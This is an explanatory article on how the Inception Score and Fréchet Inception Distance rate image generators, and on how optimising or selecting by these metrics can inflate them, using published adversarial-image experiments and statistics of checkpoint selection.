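# Selecting Image Generators by the Inception Score: When the Metric Becomes the Target

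## What the Inception Score measures and how choosing by it can go wrong

The Inception Score (IS) is an automatic rating for image generators, programs that learn from a collection of pictures to produce new ones. *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2016) proposed it as a cheap substitute for human judges. An existing image classifier labels a large batch of generated pictures, and the score rises when the classifier is confident about each picture and when its labels vary across the batch. *A Note on the Inception Score* (Barratt and Sharma, 2018) called it the most widely used metric for image generators. By then researchers were also using it to make decisions, for example about which version of a model to keep and which settings to train with. A measure that becomes a target may stop measuring what it did before. The IS is a useful case for studying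 when that happens, because researchers have optimized for it to very different degrees.

### Image generators and why they need an outside score

Most of the early work concerns generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train two neural networks against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image. The discriminator learns to tell real images from generated ones, while the generator learns to make images that the discriminator classifies as real. Diffusion models, which came later, start from pure noise and remove it over many steps. At each step, a network estimates a cleaner version of the image.

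A GAN has no fixed measure of quality of its own because the discriminator changes along with the generator. The discriminator's scores from one training run therefore cannot be used to rank models from another. The usual statistical test measures how probable unseen real images are under the model, but Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) note in *Are GANs Created Equal?* that nobody can compute this probability for a GAN, which only produces samples.

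People can judge the samples, though not very consistently. Salimans and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to tell real images from generated ones in an even mixture. The workers were right 78.7% of the time, while the researchers were right over 95% of the time. The results changed drastically once workers received feedback on their mistakes.

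### How the score works

The Inception network is a classifier trained on ImageNet, a set of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. For an image x it returns 1,000 probabilities, p(y|x), one for each class y. Averaging these over all the generated images gives p(y), the overall mix of labels. The score is

IS = exp( E[ KL( p(y|x) ‖ p(y) ) ] )

where E is the average over generated images and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. Written out, KL is the sum over classes of p(y|x) · ln( p(y|x) / p(y) ). The exponential only makes the numbers easier to compare. Salimans and colleagues advised using some 50,000 images, since part of what the score measures is variety.

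Barratt and Sharma show what the formula rewards. The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so the KL sum splits in two. One part, the sum of p(y|x) · ln p(y|x), averages over the images to −H(y|x), where H(y|x) is the mean entropy of the labels for a single image. Entropy measures uncertainty: it is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when the probability is spread evenly. The other part is the sum of −p(y|x) · ln p(y), and averaging it over the images turns p(y|x) into p(y), which leaves H(y), the entropy of the overall mix. Hence

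ln IS = H(y) − H(y|x)

A generator can therefore raise its score by producing images that are more varied across classes or that the classifier labels more confidently. Knowing the image cannot, on average, make the label less certain, so the difference between the label's entropy without the image and its average entropy given the image is never negative, and the IS is at least 1. The entropy of 1,000 classes cannot exceed ln 1,000, so the IS is at most 1,000.

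Suppose the classifier has only two classes, cat and dog, and a generator makes two images, one labelled cat and the other dog, each with the same confidence. The overall mix of labels is even whatever that confidence is, so H(y) stays at ln 2 ≈ 0.693 and the score depends only on the confidence. The highest possible score is 2.

| Confidence in each label | H(y\|x) | ln IS | IS |
|---|---|---|---|
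| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.000 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.368 | 1.44 |
| 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.637 | 1.89 |
| 0.999 | 0.008 | 0.685 | 1.98 |

When the classifier's confidence rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the score rises from 1.44 to 1.89. The dog in the image may look more realistic, or the image may equally have picked up a texture that raises the classifier's confidence but that no person would notice. The formula has no term that separates these two cases.

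The score can also overrate a generator's variety, because it counts variety only between classes. Lucic and colleagues point out that a generator with a single image for each class can get a perfect IS, and that a "memory GAN" that only stored its training images would too.

The score also depends on the code used to compute it. Barratt and Sharma ran three versions of the network on 50,000 real ImageNet validation images and got average scores between 63 and 66. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, report 232.2 for 50,000 validation images in their own pipeline. Scores are therefore comparable only when they come from the same set-up. Even small changes in the network can affect the score. Two implementations of the same Inception design, with almost identical classification accuracy (77.2% and 77.7%), gave scores of 9.7 and 10.9 to real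 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes used in much of the early GAN work.

The Inception Score is an awkward fit for CIFAR-10 because the network behind it was trained on ImageNet, which has different classes. Barratt and Sharma found a mean label entropy of 4.66 bits for real CIFAR-10 photographs, which is closer to the 6.51 bits for random pixels than to the 1.97 bits for real ImageNet photographs.

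Their simplest objection uses single numbers instead of images. Suppose the real data come from two equally common classes, with normal distributions N(−1, 2) and N(1, 2), and the classifier is the best one possible. If the 2 is a variance, the classifier gives the right-hand class a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which approaches 1 as x grows. A point at x = 1, the middle of that class, gets only 73%, while a point at x = 10, more than six standard deviations from the middle, gets 99.995%. The generator with the best score therefore outputs minus infinity and plus infinity with equal probability. It reaches the maximum score of 2, while the true distribution scores about 1.2. A uniform distribution from −100 to 100 also beats the true one. The objection is strong because even the best possible classifier only estimates which class a point belongs to, not whether the point is plausible.

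### The Fréchet Inception Distance

That gap has an obvious remedy, which is to bring in real images for comparison. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, did so with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). They passed real and generated images through the same Inception network, but instead of the class probabilities they took the 2,048 numbers that the network computes just before its final decision. They then summarised each set of images by a Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution with a mean m and a covariance matrix C. With m and C for the real images and m′ and C′ for the generated ones,

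FID = ‖m − m′‖² + Tr( C + C′ − 2(CC′)^½ )

The first term is the squared distance between the two averages. The second term compares how the features spread and vary together, where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower values are better, and zero means that both the averages and the spreads agree.

Heusel and colleagues tested the IS and FID by damaging photographs of celebrities with noise, blur, black rectangles and swirls, or by mixing in ImageNet pictures. FID rose steadily with the damage. The IS, converted into a distance so that it should also rise, fluctuated, stayed flat or, in the worst case, fell. FID also gives a poor score to the generator with one image per class, because its images vary far too little within each class. These advantages explain why FID replaced the IS as the main target, and Yang and colleagues describe FID as the field's de facto metric for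 nearly a decade.

FID still depends on the Inception network, so it can't detect differences between images that the network doesn't capture. It also reduces thousands of features to their averages and covariances, which can be the same for very different sets of images. A low FID doesn't guarantee realism. Yang and colleagues measured an FID of 1.68 between real validation images and the training set, and several recent generators score lower than that although people can still tell their output from photographs.

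### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered so that a classifier confidently gives it a label that a person would not. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) first reported them for image classifiers. It showed that a barely perceptible change to a picture, found by maximising the network's error, could make the network misclassify it. The same change often made a second network, trained on different data, misclassify the picture too.

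Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed the effect to many small changes adding up. Suppose a classifier computes a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average size m, and someone shifts every value by a tiny amount ε in whichever direction raises the sum. The sum grows by εmn. The same tiny shift therefore has a larger effect when there are more pixel values, and an input to the Inception network has about 268,000. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that real networks, though not linear, are linear enough for this to happen. Their fast gradient sign method computes how the network's error changes with each pixel value, then shifts every value by ε in the direction that increases the error, in one step. The method raised the error rate of a simple classifier of handwritten digits to 99.9%.

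Better training may not remove this weakness, because it exists before training. The Inception network is a convolutional network, and Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that convolutional networks with random weights already have the weakness. For a typical input x with d values, a change of length about ‖x‖/√d flips the output with probability at least 0.95, and one gradient step finds it. The proof covers networks of constant depth with smooth activation functions.

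All of these methods use gradients, but a researcher who picks the best-scoring model does not. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, got the same kind of failure from selection alone. They mutated images at random, kept whichever ones a classifier labelled most confidently, and repeated. Against a digit classifier, fewer than 50 rounds produced static that the network classified as digits with 99.99% confidence. An ImageNet classifier was harder to fool. When the mutations acted on single pixels, median confidence across the 1,000 classes was only 21.59% after 20,000 rounds, although 45 classes passed 99%. When they acted on a small program that draws regular patterns, the median reached 88.11% after 5,000 rounds. Selection can therefore find images that fool a classifier, but its success depends on how many rounds it runs and what the candidate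 images look like to begin with.

### Choosing by a score

Researchers can use a score to make many of the training choices that a generator's loss function does not settle. In early stopping, they keep the training checkpoint with the best score instead of the last one. In a hyperparameter search, they train many versions with different settings, such as the learning rate, and keep the one that scores best. Choosing among trained models in this way is called model selection, and it includes choosing their architecture, the layout of the network.

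None of this is bad practice in itself. GAN training is unstable, and Heusel and colleagues had good reason to end their runs when FID stopped falling. The habit persists in *Revisiting GAN with Bayes-Optimal Discrimination* (2025), which evaluates every checkpoint by FID and reports the best results of its parameter sweeps.

The important quantity is the selection pressure, which is how far choosing by a score moves the result from what an unselected draw would give. If the candidates' scores follow a bell curve, the best of 10 lies on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5 and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. Going from 10 candidates to 1,000 therefore takes a hundred times the computation but only roughly doubles the pressure. Gradient methods don't slow down in this way, because each step builds on the last. Neither did selection in Nguyen and colleagues'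 experiments, where every round started from the winners of earlier ones.

When Salimans and colleagues introduced the Inception Score, they warned that optimising it directly would produce adversarial examples. They had some evidence in its favour, including a test in which workers did worse at spotting fakes among the highest-scoring samples, but they recommended it only as a "rough guide" for models "trained via some independent criterion". Independence matters because training a GAN generator against its discriminator creates no particular pressure to exploit quirks of the Inception network, so a high score is some evidence of quality.

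Barratt and Sharma argued in 2018 that common practice had eroded this independence. A team that uses the IS for early stopping, hyperparameter tuning or choosing an architecture is optimising it indirectly, which they thought would "similarly tend to produce models" that drift towards adversarial examples. They argued that the research community also optimises the score implicitly when it promotes high-scoring models, but that the effect would probably be significant only if this continued "over a long time scale".

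Their evidence is stronger for direct optimisation than for indirect optimisation. They demonstrated the direct case with altered images that reached nearly perfect scores, but argued the indirect case only by analogy, and named no particular papers so as not to single anyone out. The analogy is incomplete because early stopping can only pick from checkpoints that training against a discriminator has produced. If none of those checkpoints makes adversarial images, early stopping can't select one that does. However, the score can mislead even when no generator makes outright adversarial images. It is enough that candidates differ slightly in how well they suit the Inception network, and that the winner is chosen partly because of this difference.

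### Four ways a proxy fails

The IS is a proxy, measured in place of the realism and variety that matter. According to Goodhart's law, a proxy tends to lose its link with the goal once people use it as a target. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, for a remark he made about monetary policy in 1975. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms behind it.

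The **regressional** problem arises because the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for high noise. If quality and noise vary equally, half of the winner's lead is noise on average. Lucic and colleagues found this problem in published GAN comparisons. The same algorithm scores differently with a different random seed, so reporting only the best of many runs overstates how good the algorithm is. They urged researchers to report the distribution of results instead. With enough tuning and restarts, most of the models in their study reached similar scores. Every imperfect measure has this problem, but it is the mildest of the four, because the winner is still better on average than a random pick, even though it is worse than its score suggests.

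In an **extremal** failure, the relation that held for ordinary cases breaks down at extreme values of the proxy. *Embedded Agency* (2019) says that "optimizing too hard" leads out of the typical range. The infinite outputs in Barratt and Sharma's one-dimensional example show this in its purest form. Goodfellow and colleagues compared classifiers with the same failure to a "Potemkin village" that looks sound on natural data but fails elsewhere. The problem can also arise more gradually. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025), a thesis on efficient machine learning, observes that researchers established FID's agreement with human judgement when generated images were much worse. The thesis argues that because this agreement was never perfect, the discrepancies grow as the generators improve.

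**Causal.** Here someone intervenes on the system, and the intervention cuts the link between proxy and goal. Among ordinary photographs, a confident label and a realistic look go together because a clear object in view causes both. A procedure that raises the confidence by itself leaves the object out. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a parallel from language models: if long answers tend to be good only because informative answers run long, selecting for length yields longer answers that are no better. Manheim and Garrabrant's bluntest subtype is metric manipulation, as when a teacher simply changes the grades. Chen (2026), in *What FID Hides*, did this to FID. Starting from noise, he adjusted 512 small images until the average and covariance of their Inception features matched those of ImageNet. The result still looked like noise, and its FID was 24.7, against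 58.6 for an equal number of held-out real images. (With so few images even real ones get a high value.)

**Adversarial** failure occurs when another agent with its own goals responds to the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant recall the story of a colonial bounty on dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras. For image generators, the agents are research groups. Readers and reviewers want better generators but reward better scores, so a group that wants recognition can, without any dishonesty, spend its effort on whatever raises the score. This mechanism is the closest to the field-wide drift that Barratt and Sharma described.

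The word "adversarial" can mislead here, because an adversarial example need not involve an adversary. When researchers alter images to raise the IS of their own generator, that is a case of the causal and extremal mechanisms. The categories also overlap elsewhere, and some readers doubt that they belong together. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a response to an earlier version of the list, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful and that the regressional effect does not seem to be what the original law was about.

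That second objection bears on the dispute over the IS. If choosing checkpoints by the score causes only regressional error, it wastes some effort and exaggerates progress but still improves generators. Barratt and Sharma's prediction of a drift towards adversarial examples is a much stronger, extremal claim. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, make a similar distinction mathematically. Under their weak form of the law, optimising the measure too far becomes useless for the goal, and under the strong form it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, that is, on how often very large errors occur, and that long tails make harm more likely. Adversarial examples are such errors for the Inception network, but they are rare among the images that an ordinary generator makes.

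Distinguishing the two situations requires a held-out measure that was not used in the selection, such as human judgement or an unrelated network. If the held-out measure improves less than the score, the loss looks regressional. If it gets worse while the score keeps rising, selection has gone past the point where the score was a useful guide.

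## Images altered to raise the score directly

The most direct way to raise an Inception Score is to change the pixels of the images. Salimans and colleagues warned that this would produce adversarial examples, and Barratt and Sharma did it in an appendix to their note. Other researchers have since done the same with the FID. These experiments optimize the scores far harder than any team does when choosing between models.

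### Cycling through the classes

Barratt and Sharma's "generator" is a short loop around the Inception network, with no training of its own. It takes a starting image and a target class j, and repeatedly applies the fast gradient sign method to raise the classifier's probability for that class:

x ← x + ε · sgn( ∇ₓ p(y = j | x) )

The loop repeats this step 100 times with ε = 0.001, outputs the image and moves on to the next class, returning to the first after the thousandth. Each pixel value can change by at most 0.1 in total, which is a tenth of the range if values run from 0 to 1.

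Starting from random pixels, the loop reached an IS of 986.10. Barratt and Sharma then started from the output of a Wasserstein GAN, a common GAN variant, trained on CIFAR-10, and reached a score of about 900 (900.15 in the main text, 900.10 in the appendix). The best published scores at the time were around 10. They reported that the altered images looked no more natural than the GAN's original output.

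Since ln IS = H(y) − H(y|x), a perfect score of 1,000 requires an even mix of labels over the whole batch and complete certainty about each image. The scores come so close to this maximum because cycling through the classes evens out the labels and the gradient steps make the classifier nearly certain of each one. The logarithm of 986.10 is only 0.014 below ln 1,000, so if the mix is exactly even, the average label entropy is 0.014. This corresponds to about 99.9% confidence in one class, with the remainder spread evenly over the others. A score of 900 corresponds to about 99.2% confidence, so near the top of the scale, an increase of less than one percentage point in confidence raises the score by more than 80 points.

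Real photographs cannot score this high. Barratt and Sharma measured an average label entropy of 1.97 bits for ImageNet validation images, so even a set of them spread equally across the classifier's 1,000 labels could score no more than 1,000/2^1.97, or about 255. The score also fails to measure variety. Ten equally common kinds of picture, each given its own label with certainty, have an IS of exactly 10. When a GAN that learned only ten kinds of picture scores 900, the classifier's labels are as varied as they would be for 900 such kinds.

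### Noise with good scores, photographs with bad ones

Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs*, both raised and lowered the IS and the FID by altering images. Each score describes a whole set of images, but attacking the images one at a time was enough to change it.

To get a high IS, they chose a random class for each image, started from random pixels and took 100 gradient steps towards a confident prediction of that class. To get a low FID, they paired each noise image with a real photograph and reduced the distance between their Inception features. If each noise image has the same features as its paired photograph, the feature means and covariances that FID compares also match.

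To worsen the scores of real photographs, the attacks pushed each one away from its own label or features. They limited the change in any pixel value to 0.005 or 0.01, too little for a person to notice. Each column of the table gives the results of a separate attack on that column's score.

| Images | IS, CIFAR-10 | IS, ImageNet | FID, CIFAR-10 | FID, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 11.54 | 250.74 | 0 | 0 |
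| Photographs changed by up to 0.005 | 2.62 | 3.08 | 142 | 3,013 |
| Photographs changed by up to 0.01 | 2.50 | 2.88 | 473 | 7,929 |
| Optimised noise | 94.87 | 136.82 | 9.94 | 1.05 |

The noise at ImageNet size has a lower FID than the 1.68 that Yang and colleagues measured between real validation images and the training set, although the two figures come from different pipelines. The noise scores better partly because it was designed to match the features of the reference photographs. A generator that had memorised those photographs would benefit in the same way.

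The noise scored an IS of 136.82, far below Barratt and Sharma's 986, although both teams started from random pixels and took 100 steps. The kind of step probably explains the difference. A signed step moves every pixel value by the full amount, while an ordinary gradient step hardly moves those with a small gradient. A middling score from one of these attacks is therefore weak evidence that the metric resists them.

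A trained generator gives less control over the images to an attacker, who can change them only through the generator's inputs. Alfarra and colleagues tested this on StyleGAN2, a GAN trained on photographs of faces. They adjusted the random numbers it starts from to find faces whose features were far from those of real faces. This raised the FID from 2.65 to 31.68 and gave the faces obvious artefacts. A milder attack of only 20 steps on an intermediate layer raised the FID to 6.42.

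Alfarra and colleagues then repeated the first attack with truncation, a sampling setting that gives up variety for cleaner pictures. This time the faces still looked good, but the FID ended at 34.10, slightly worse than for the damaged faces. They take this as evidence that FID is unreliable. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because truncation had already raised the FID to about 21.8 before the attack, and a measure of variety should get worse when variety falls. Their attacks through the generator also only made the FID worse. Selection by FID would go wrong in the opposite case, where bad faces get a good FID, and they did not search for such faces.

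### Matching the averages

FID uses only the averages and covariances of image features, so an attacker can get a low FID without copying the features of any particular photograph. Chen used gradient descent on the pixels to make 512 noise images that matched only these statistics. They got an FID of 24.7, compared with 58.6 for held-out photographs. A repeat on CIFAR-10 gave 31.1 for the noise images and 76.0 for the photographs.

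It may seem odd that real images score as badly as 58.6 against other real images. Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, explain why. The average of a small sample misses the true average by some random amount. Over many samples these misses cancel out, but FID squares them, and squares don't cancel. For two independent samples of n images from the same source, the first term of FID comes to 2·Tr(C)/n on average, although its true value is zero. The second term behaves similarly, so that approximately

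FID from n images = true FID + K/n

where K depends on the generator.

The covariance causes extra trouble when there are fewer images than features. Berthet, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MIND*, note that the estimate is then rank-deficient, which means that it has no spread at all in some directions. The Inception features have 2,048 dimensions and 512 images can vary in at most 511 directions, so at least 1,537 directions show no variation. Chen's comparisons of real CIFAR-10 images with each other show how quickly the baseline falls:

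| Images in each set | FID between two real sets | FID × number of images |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 121.0 | 24,200 |
| 2,000 | 24.3 | 48,600 |
| 2,500 | 19.5 | 48,800 |
| 25,000 | 1.99 | 49,800 |

From 2,000 images upwards the product in the last column hardly changes, as the formula predicts. At 200 images the approximation breaks down.

The FID of 58.6 for real photographs in Chen's experiment is therefore almost entirely sampling error. The noise images are largely free of this error because Chen fitted them to the same reference used to score them. The experiment shows that a set of images with no recognisable pictures can get a better FID than real photographs under identical scoring. It does not show that noise resembles ImageNet more closely than photographs do. With 25,000 images, the photographs would score close to zero, leaving the noise little room to score better.

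Chong and Forsyth show that sampling error lowers the IS, because a finite batch makes the overall mix of labels look less even than it is. The usual code scores images in groups of 5,000. If Barratt and Sharma had drawn classes at random, chance unevenness would have lowered ln IS by about 999/(2 × 5,000) ≈ 0.1, capping the score near 905. Cycling through the classes avoids this by giving each class exactly five images in every group.

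Sampling error also complicates honest comparisons, because K differs between generators. Chong and Forsyth trained two GANs with the same architecture and found that which one had the better FID depended on the number of images. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) proves that FID has no unbiased estimator, so a better formula cannot remove the problem entirely.

A different statistic might detect Chen's noise, even if it uses the same features. Chen's own measure, ZID, compares how similar images are to each other within and between the evaluated and reference sets. It gave the noise 17.2 and the held-out photographs 0.86, where higher means further from the reference. The Kernel Inception Distance, a common alternative to FID, did not detect the noise. It was practically zero for both the noise and the photographs, although Chen had not targeted it.

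Berthet and colleagues propose another alternative, also called MIND. It projects the features onto many random directions, sorts the values along each one and compares the sorted lists, so it reflects the whole shape of the distribution. To test it, they calculated 4,096 target points in feature space, two for each of the 2,048 main directions in which the real features vary. The two points lie on opposite sides of the real average, each at a distance √Tr(C) from it. With suitable weights, the 4,096 points have exactly the average and covariance C of the real features. They then adjusted the pixels of 4,096 copies of a single image to bring each copy's features closer to its own target.

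The copies still looked identical, but their FID fell to 11.2% of its starting value. MIND fell to 31.1%, so it was less affected but still vulnerable. A set with no variety starts with a very poor FID, so the reduced score may still not be good. Even so, the test weakens a main argument for using FID over the IS, which is that FID gets worse when a generator keeps making the same picture.

ZID and MIND can only help against attacks that target the averages. Alfarra and colleagues gave each noise image the features of a real photograph. Almost no difference remains for any statistic on those features to detect, so catching this attack requires a different network.

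### Gradient ascent on a robust classifier

Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to changes that people cannot see. Ordinary training looks for the weights θ with the lowest average loss L on the training images. Adversarial training looks for the lowest loss after the worst small change δ to each image:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ κ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

where κ limits the size of the change.

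Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, trained a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, in this way. Then, much as Barratt and Sharma had done, they chose a class and adjusted the pixels along the gradient of its score for 60 steps. This time recognisable objects appeared. On an ordinary classifier, the same procedure produces "imperceptible and meaningless modifications", according to *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022), which uses robust classifiers to steer diffusion models.

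The comparison with Barratt and Sharma is uncontrolled, because Santurkar and colleagues started from blurry seeds, drawn from a Gaussian fitted to real images of the class, and allowed larger changes. The seeds can't fully explain the difference, though, because their method also turned photographs of one class into recognisable pictures of another.

They compared their Inception Scores with those of BigGAN, the leading ImageNet GAN of the day, and WGAN-GP, an older one:

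| Source of images | IS, ImageNet | IS, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Training photographs | 331.9 | 11.2 |
| Robust classifier | 259.0 | 7.5 |
| BigGAN | 233.1 | 9.22 |
| WGAN-GP | 11.6 | 8.4 |

On ImageNet, a classifier that was right only 45% of the time achieved a higher Inception Score than the best GAN. The classifier's images were 224 pixels across and BigGAN's were 256, and image size affects the score. BigGAN gets only 166.5 at 128 pixels. On CIFAR-10, the method scored lower than both GANs.

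FID reverses the ImageNet ranking, with 36.0 for the robust classifier and 7.4 for BigGAN. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that their samples are "essentially adversarial examples", which transfer between networks and so receive very confident labels from the Inception network. GANs, by contrast, are trained to produce images indistinguishable from real ones. FID is not a fully independent check because it uses the same Inception network, but a fivefold difference is hard to dismiss. Santurkar and colleagues had not optimised against the Inception network, so raising the confidence of a related classifier was enough to inflate the IS, even though the images had real content.

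Alfarra and colleagues applied the same remedy to the metric by training an Inception network adversarially on ImageNet, from scratch, and using its features to compute a robust FID, or R-FID. A change of 0.01 per pixel value had raised the ordinary FID of ImageNet photographs to 7,929. The same change raised the R-FID to only 4.5 in the more strongly trained of two versions. Attacks on StyleGAN2's inputs raised the R-FID from 113.8 to 162.8, but only by badly damaging the faces.

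R-FID is only a partial repair. When the allowed change grew from 0.01 to 0.03, the same version of R-FID rose to 264.6. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.4, which ruins a picture, raised it only to 198.3. A small, well-aimed change can therefore still raise the score more than severe visible damage. The score of 113.8 for unaltered StyleGAN2 faces is also hard to interpret. Alfarra and colleagues take it to mean that the generated faces are further from real ones than they look, but the robust network may just be sensitive to differences that don't matter to people. They also kept FID's statistic, so R-FID still reduces the features to an average and a covariance.

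### From altered pixels to chosen models

The attacks that produced high-scoring noise used far more information from the score than model selection does. One signed gradient step on one image uses a separate direction for each of about 268,000 pixel values. A team that keeps the best of 100 checkpoints uses less than seven bits of information from the score. Researchers can also use the gradient to adjust a generator's weights, which gives the score much more influence than choosing checkpoints does but limits the search to images the generator can make.

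Barratt and Sharma's experiment, and the later ones on FID, prove that bad images can get excellent scores and that gradient-based optimization can find such images. Showing whether choosing among trained models also leads towards them would require candidates from real training runs.

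## Choosing checkpoints and training settings by the score

In GAN papers from 2016 to 2019, several well-known teams described how they used the Inception Score to choose models.

The clearest case is *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* (Karras, Aila and colleagues, 2017). Its Progressive GAN starts with images of 4 × 4 pixels and adds layers for finer detail during training. On CIFAR-10, without class labels, it reached a record IS of 8.80, against a previous best of 7.90. The 8.80 is "the highest score observed during training runs", so this was early stopping by the IS.

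Karras and colleagues also trained the model from ten random starting points, took the highest score within each run, and got a mean of 8.56 with a standard deviation of 0.06. They considered this the more meaningful result because "one can be lucky with individual runs (as we were)".

Other teams used the score to choose an architecture. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) introduced WGAN-GP, a training method stable enough to let the team try a wider range of networks. One of these networks set a record Inception Score of 7.86 on CIFAR-10.

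BigGAN is harder to classify. Brock, Donahue and Simonyan trained it on ImageNet in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (2018). Their large models eventually collapsed, with image quality falling from its peak to its lowest point within a few hundred training steps. For their main comparison of model variants, they reported scores from checkpoints "saved just before collapse". The collapse determined the stopping point, and they do not describe picking the checkpoint with the highest IS.

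The score influenced BigGAN's settings. Brock and colleagues tried 49 combinations of learning rates, nine strengths of a penalty on the discriminator's gradients, and several other sweeps. The penalty could prevent collapse altogether, but it lowered the IS by 45% at its default strength and by 20% at the weakest strength that still worked. They therefore kept the unstable version and stopped its training early. They knew of Barratt and Sharma's criticism, and described the IS and FID as approximate measures with notable flaws.

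### How high luck alone can go

Suppose a team trains k models that are equally good and differ only in their random seeds. If the scores follow a bell curve, the chance that all k fall below a value x is Φ(x)^k, where Φ(x) is the chance that a single one does. The average of the highest score, in standard deviations above the mean, is then

E[max] = ∫ x · k · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(k−1) dx

where φ is the height of the bell curve. This gives 1.54 for 10 runs, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. The table applies these leads to the spread between seeds that Karras and colleagues measured over ten runs and Brock and colleagues over eight.

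| Equally good runs | Lead of the best, in standard deviations | Progressive GAN, CIFAR-10 (8.56 ± 0.06) | BigGAN, ImageNet (99.31 ± 2.10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 8.65 | 102.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 8.71 | 104.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 8.75 | 106.1 |

Some published advances were small enough that picking the best of several runs could have produced them. The score of 7.90 that Progressive GAN beat was only 0.04 above WGAN-GP's 7.86. If WGAN-GP's scores varied as much between seeds as Progressive GAN's, the best of ten runs that differed only in their seed would beat their average by 0.09. The "±" in tables of these scores can mislead readers about this variation. For the 8.80 record, it is the standard deviation that the scoring code returns, which measures variation between groups of images from one trained network and doesn't show what another seed would give.

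The same problem affects comparisons between versions of one model. BigGAN without three of its refinements averaged an Inception Score of 92.98, with a standard deviation of 4.27. The best of ten such runs would score about 99.6 on average, slightly above the full version's average of 99.31. Brock and colleagues avoided this problem by reporting averages.

Larger gains remain when the mean over several runs replaces the best run. Progressive GAN's mean Inception Score over ten runs is still 0.66 above the earlier record, or 11 standard deviations, but using the mean instead of the best run removes more than a quarter of the reported gain of 0.90.

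The record run's score is surprisingly high, even for a lucky run. It is four standard deviations above the mean of the ten runs, and no score in a set of ten can be more than three from the set's own mean, so the record run was not one of the ten. Allowing for the uncertainty in estimating the spread from only ten runs, the chance that one further run would score this high is about 1 in 500. Karras and colleagues may have picked the record run from a much larger pool or used slightly different settings, or the scores may have a longer tail than a bell curve.

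If someone retrains the winning model with a new seed, its lead disappears on average, because the runs were equally good to begin with. The winning checkpoint keeps most of its lead when it is scored again on new images. The code's ± of 0.05 describes the spread between groups of 5,000 images, assuming the usual ten groups, so the error in a score from 50,000 images is about 0.05/√10 ≈ 0.016. This error accounts for about 7% of the variance between seeds, so the best of ten would keep about 93% of its lead, or 0.086 of 0.092 points. If the team had chosen using only 5,000 images per model, the winner would keep about 57%.

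A checkpoint that got a high IS by luck is still a good network to use, at least as measured by the IS, but it is poor evidence that the training method is good.

### Errors that return with the same classifier

A candidate's score can be written as Q + E + N, where Q is the part due to real quality, E is the part the classifier wrongly rewards, and N is the noise from using a limited number of images. If the three are independent and normally distributed, the winner's expected lead over the average candidate divides among them in proportion to their variances. Scoring the winner again on new images removes the expected part of its lead due to N but not the part due to E, because the classifier makes the same mistakes on the new images. If E caused a tenth of the variance between Progressive GAN runs, it would account for about 0.015 points of the expected lead of the best of 100 runs.

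Estimating E would take several classifiers and many runs of the same model. Barratt and Sharma had the classifiers, but tested them on real photographs:

| | Inception v2, TensorFlow | Inception v3, Torch | Inception v3, Keras |
|---|---|---|---|
| IS of CIFAR-10 photographs | 11.24 | 9.74 | 10.85 |
| IS of ImageNet validation photographs | 63.03 | 63.70 | 65.94 |
| Classification accuracy on ImageNet | 75.6% | 77.2% | 77.7% |

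On CIFAR-10, the choice of Inception network changes the score by 1.5 points, more than Progressive GAN's whole improvement over earlier work. The difference between networks also depends on the images. The TensorFlow network scores the CIFAR-10 photographs 15% higher than the Torch network does, but the ImageNet photographs 1% lower. A constant difference would do no harm within a single search, because it would apply to every candidate, but one that varies could change which candidate scores highest. Checkpoints from one training run resemble each other far more than these two datasets do, so the difference may vary much less between them.

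Brock and colleagues found a larger distortion with a single network. At 128 pixels, ImageNet's training photographs have an IS of 233, while its validation photographs, which show the same classes, have an IS of only 166. The Inception network was trained on the first set, so it labels those photographs more confidently. For the same reason, choosing generators by IS would favour one that reproduced its training images.

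The scoring procedure adds another arbitrary choice, the number of groups that the code scores separately and then averages. Barratt and Sharma varied this number while keeping the total at 50,000 images:

| Groups | 1 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean IS | 9.91 | 9.87 | 9.81 | 9.67 | 9.45 | 9.09 |

Up to 100 groups, each additional group lowers the score by about 0.005 points because of the sampling error that Chong and Forsyth described. The 9.87 for ten groups also differs from the 9.74 in the other table, although both used the Torch network and the same group size. The paper that reports both scores does not explain the gap of 0.13, which is larger than the expected gain from picking the best of ten Progressive GAN runs.

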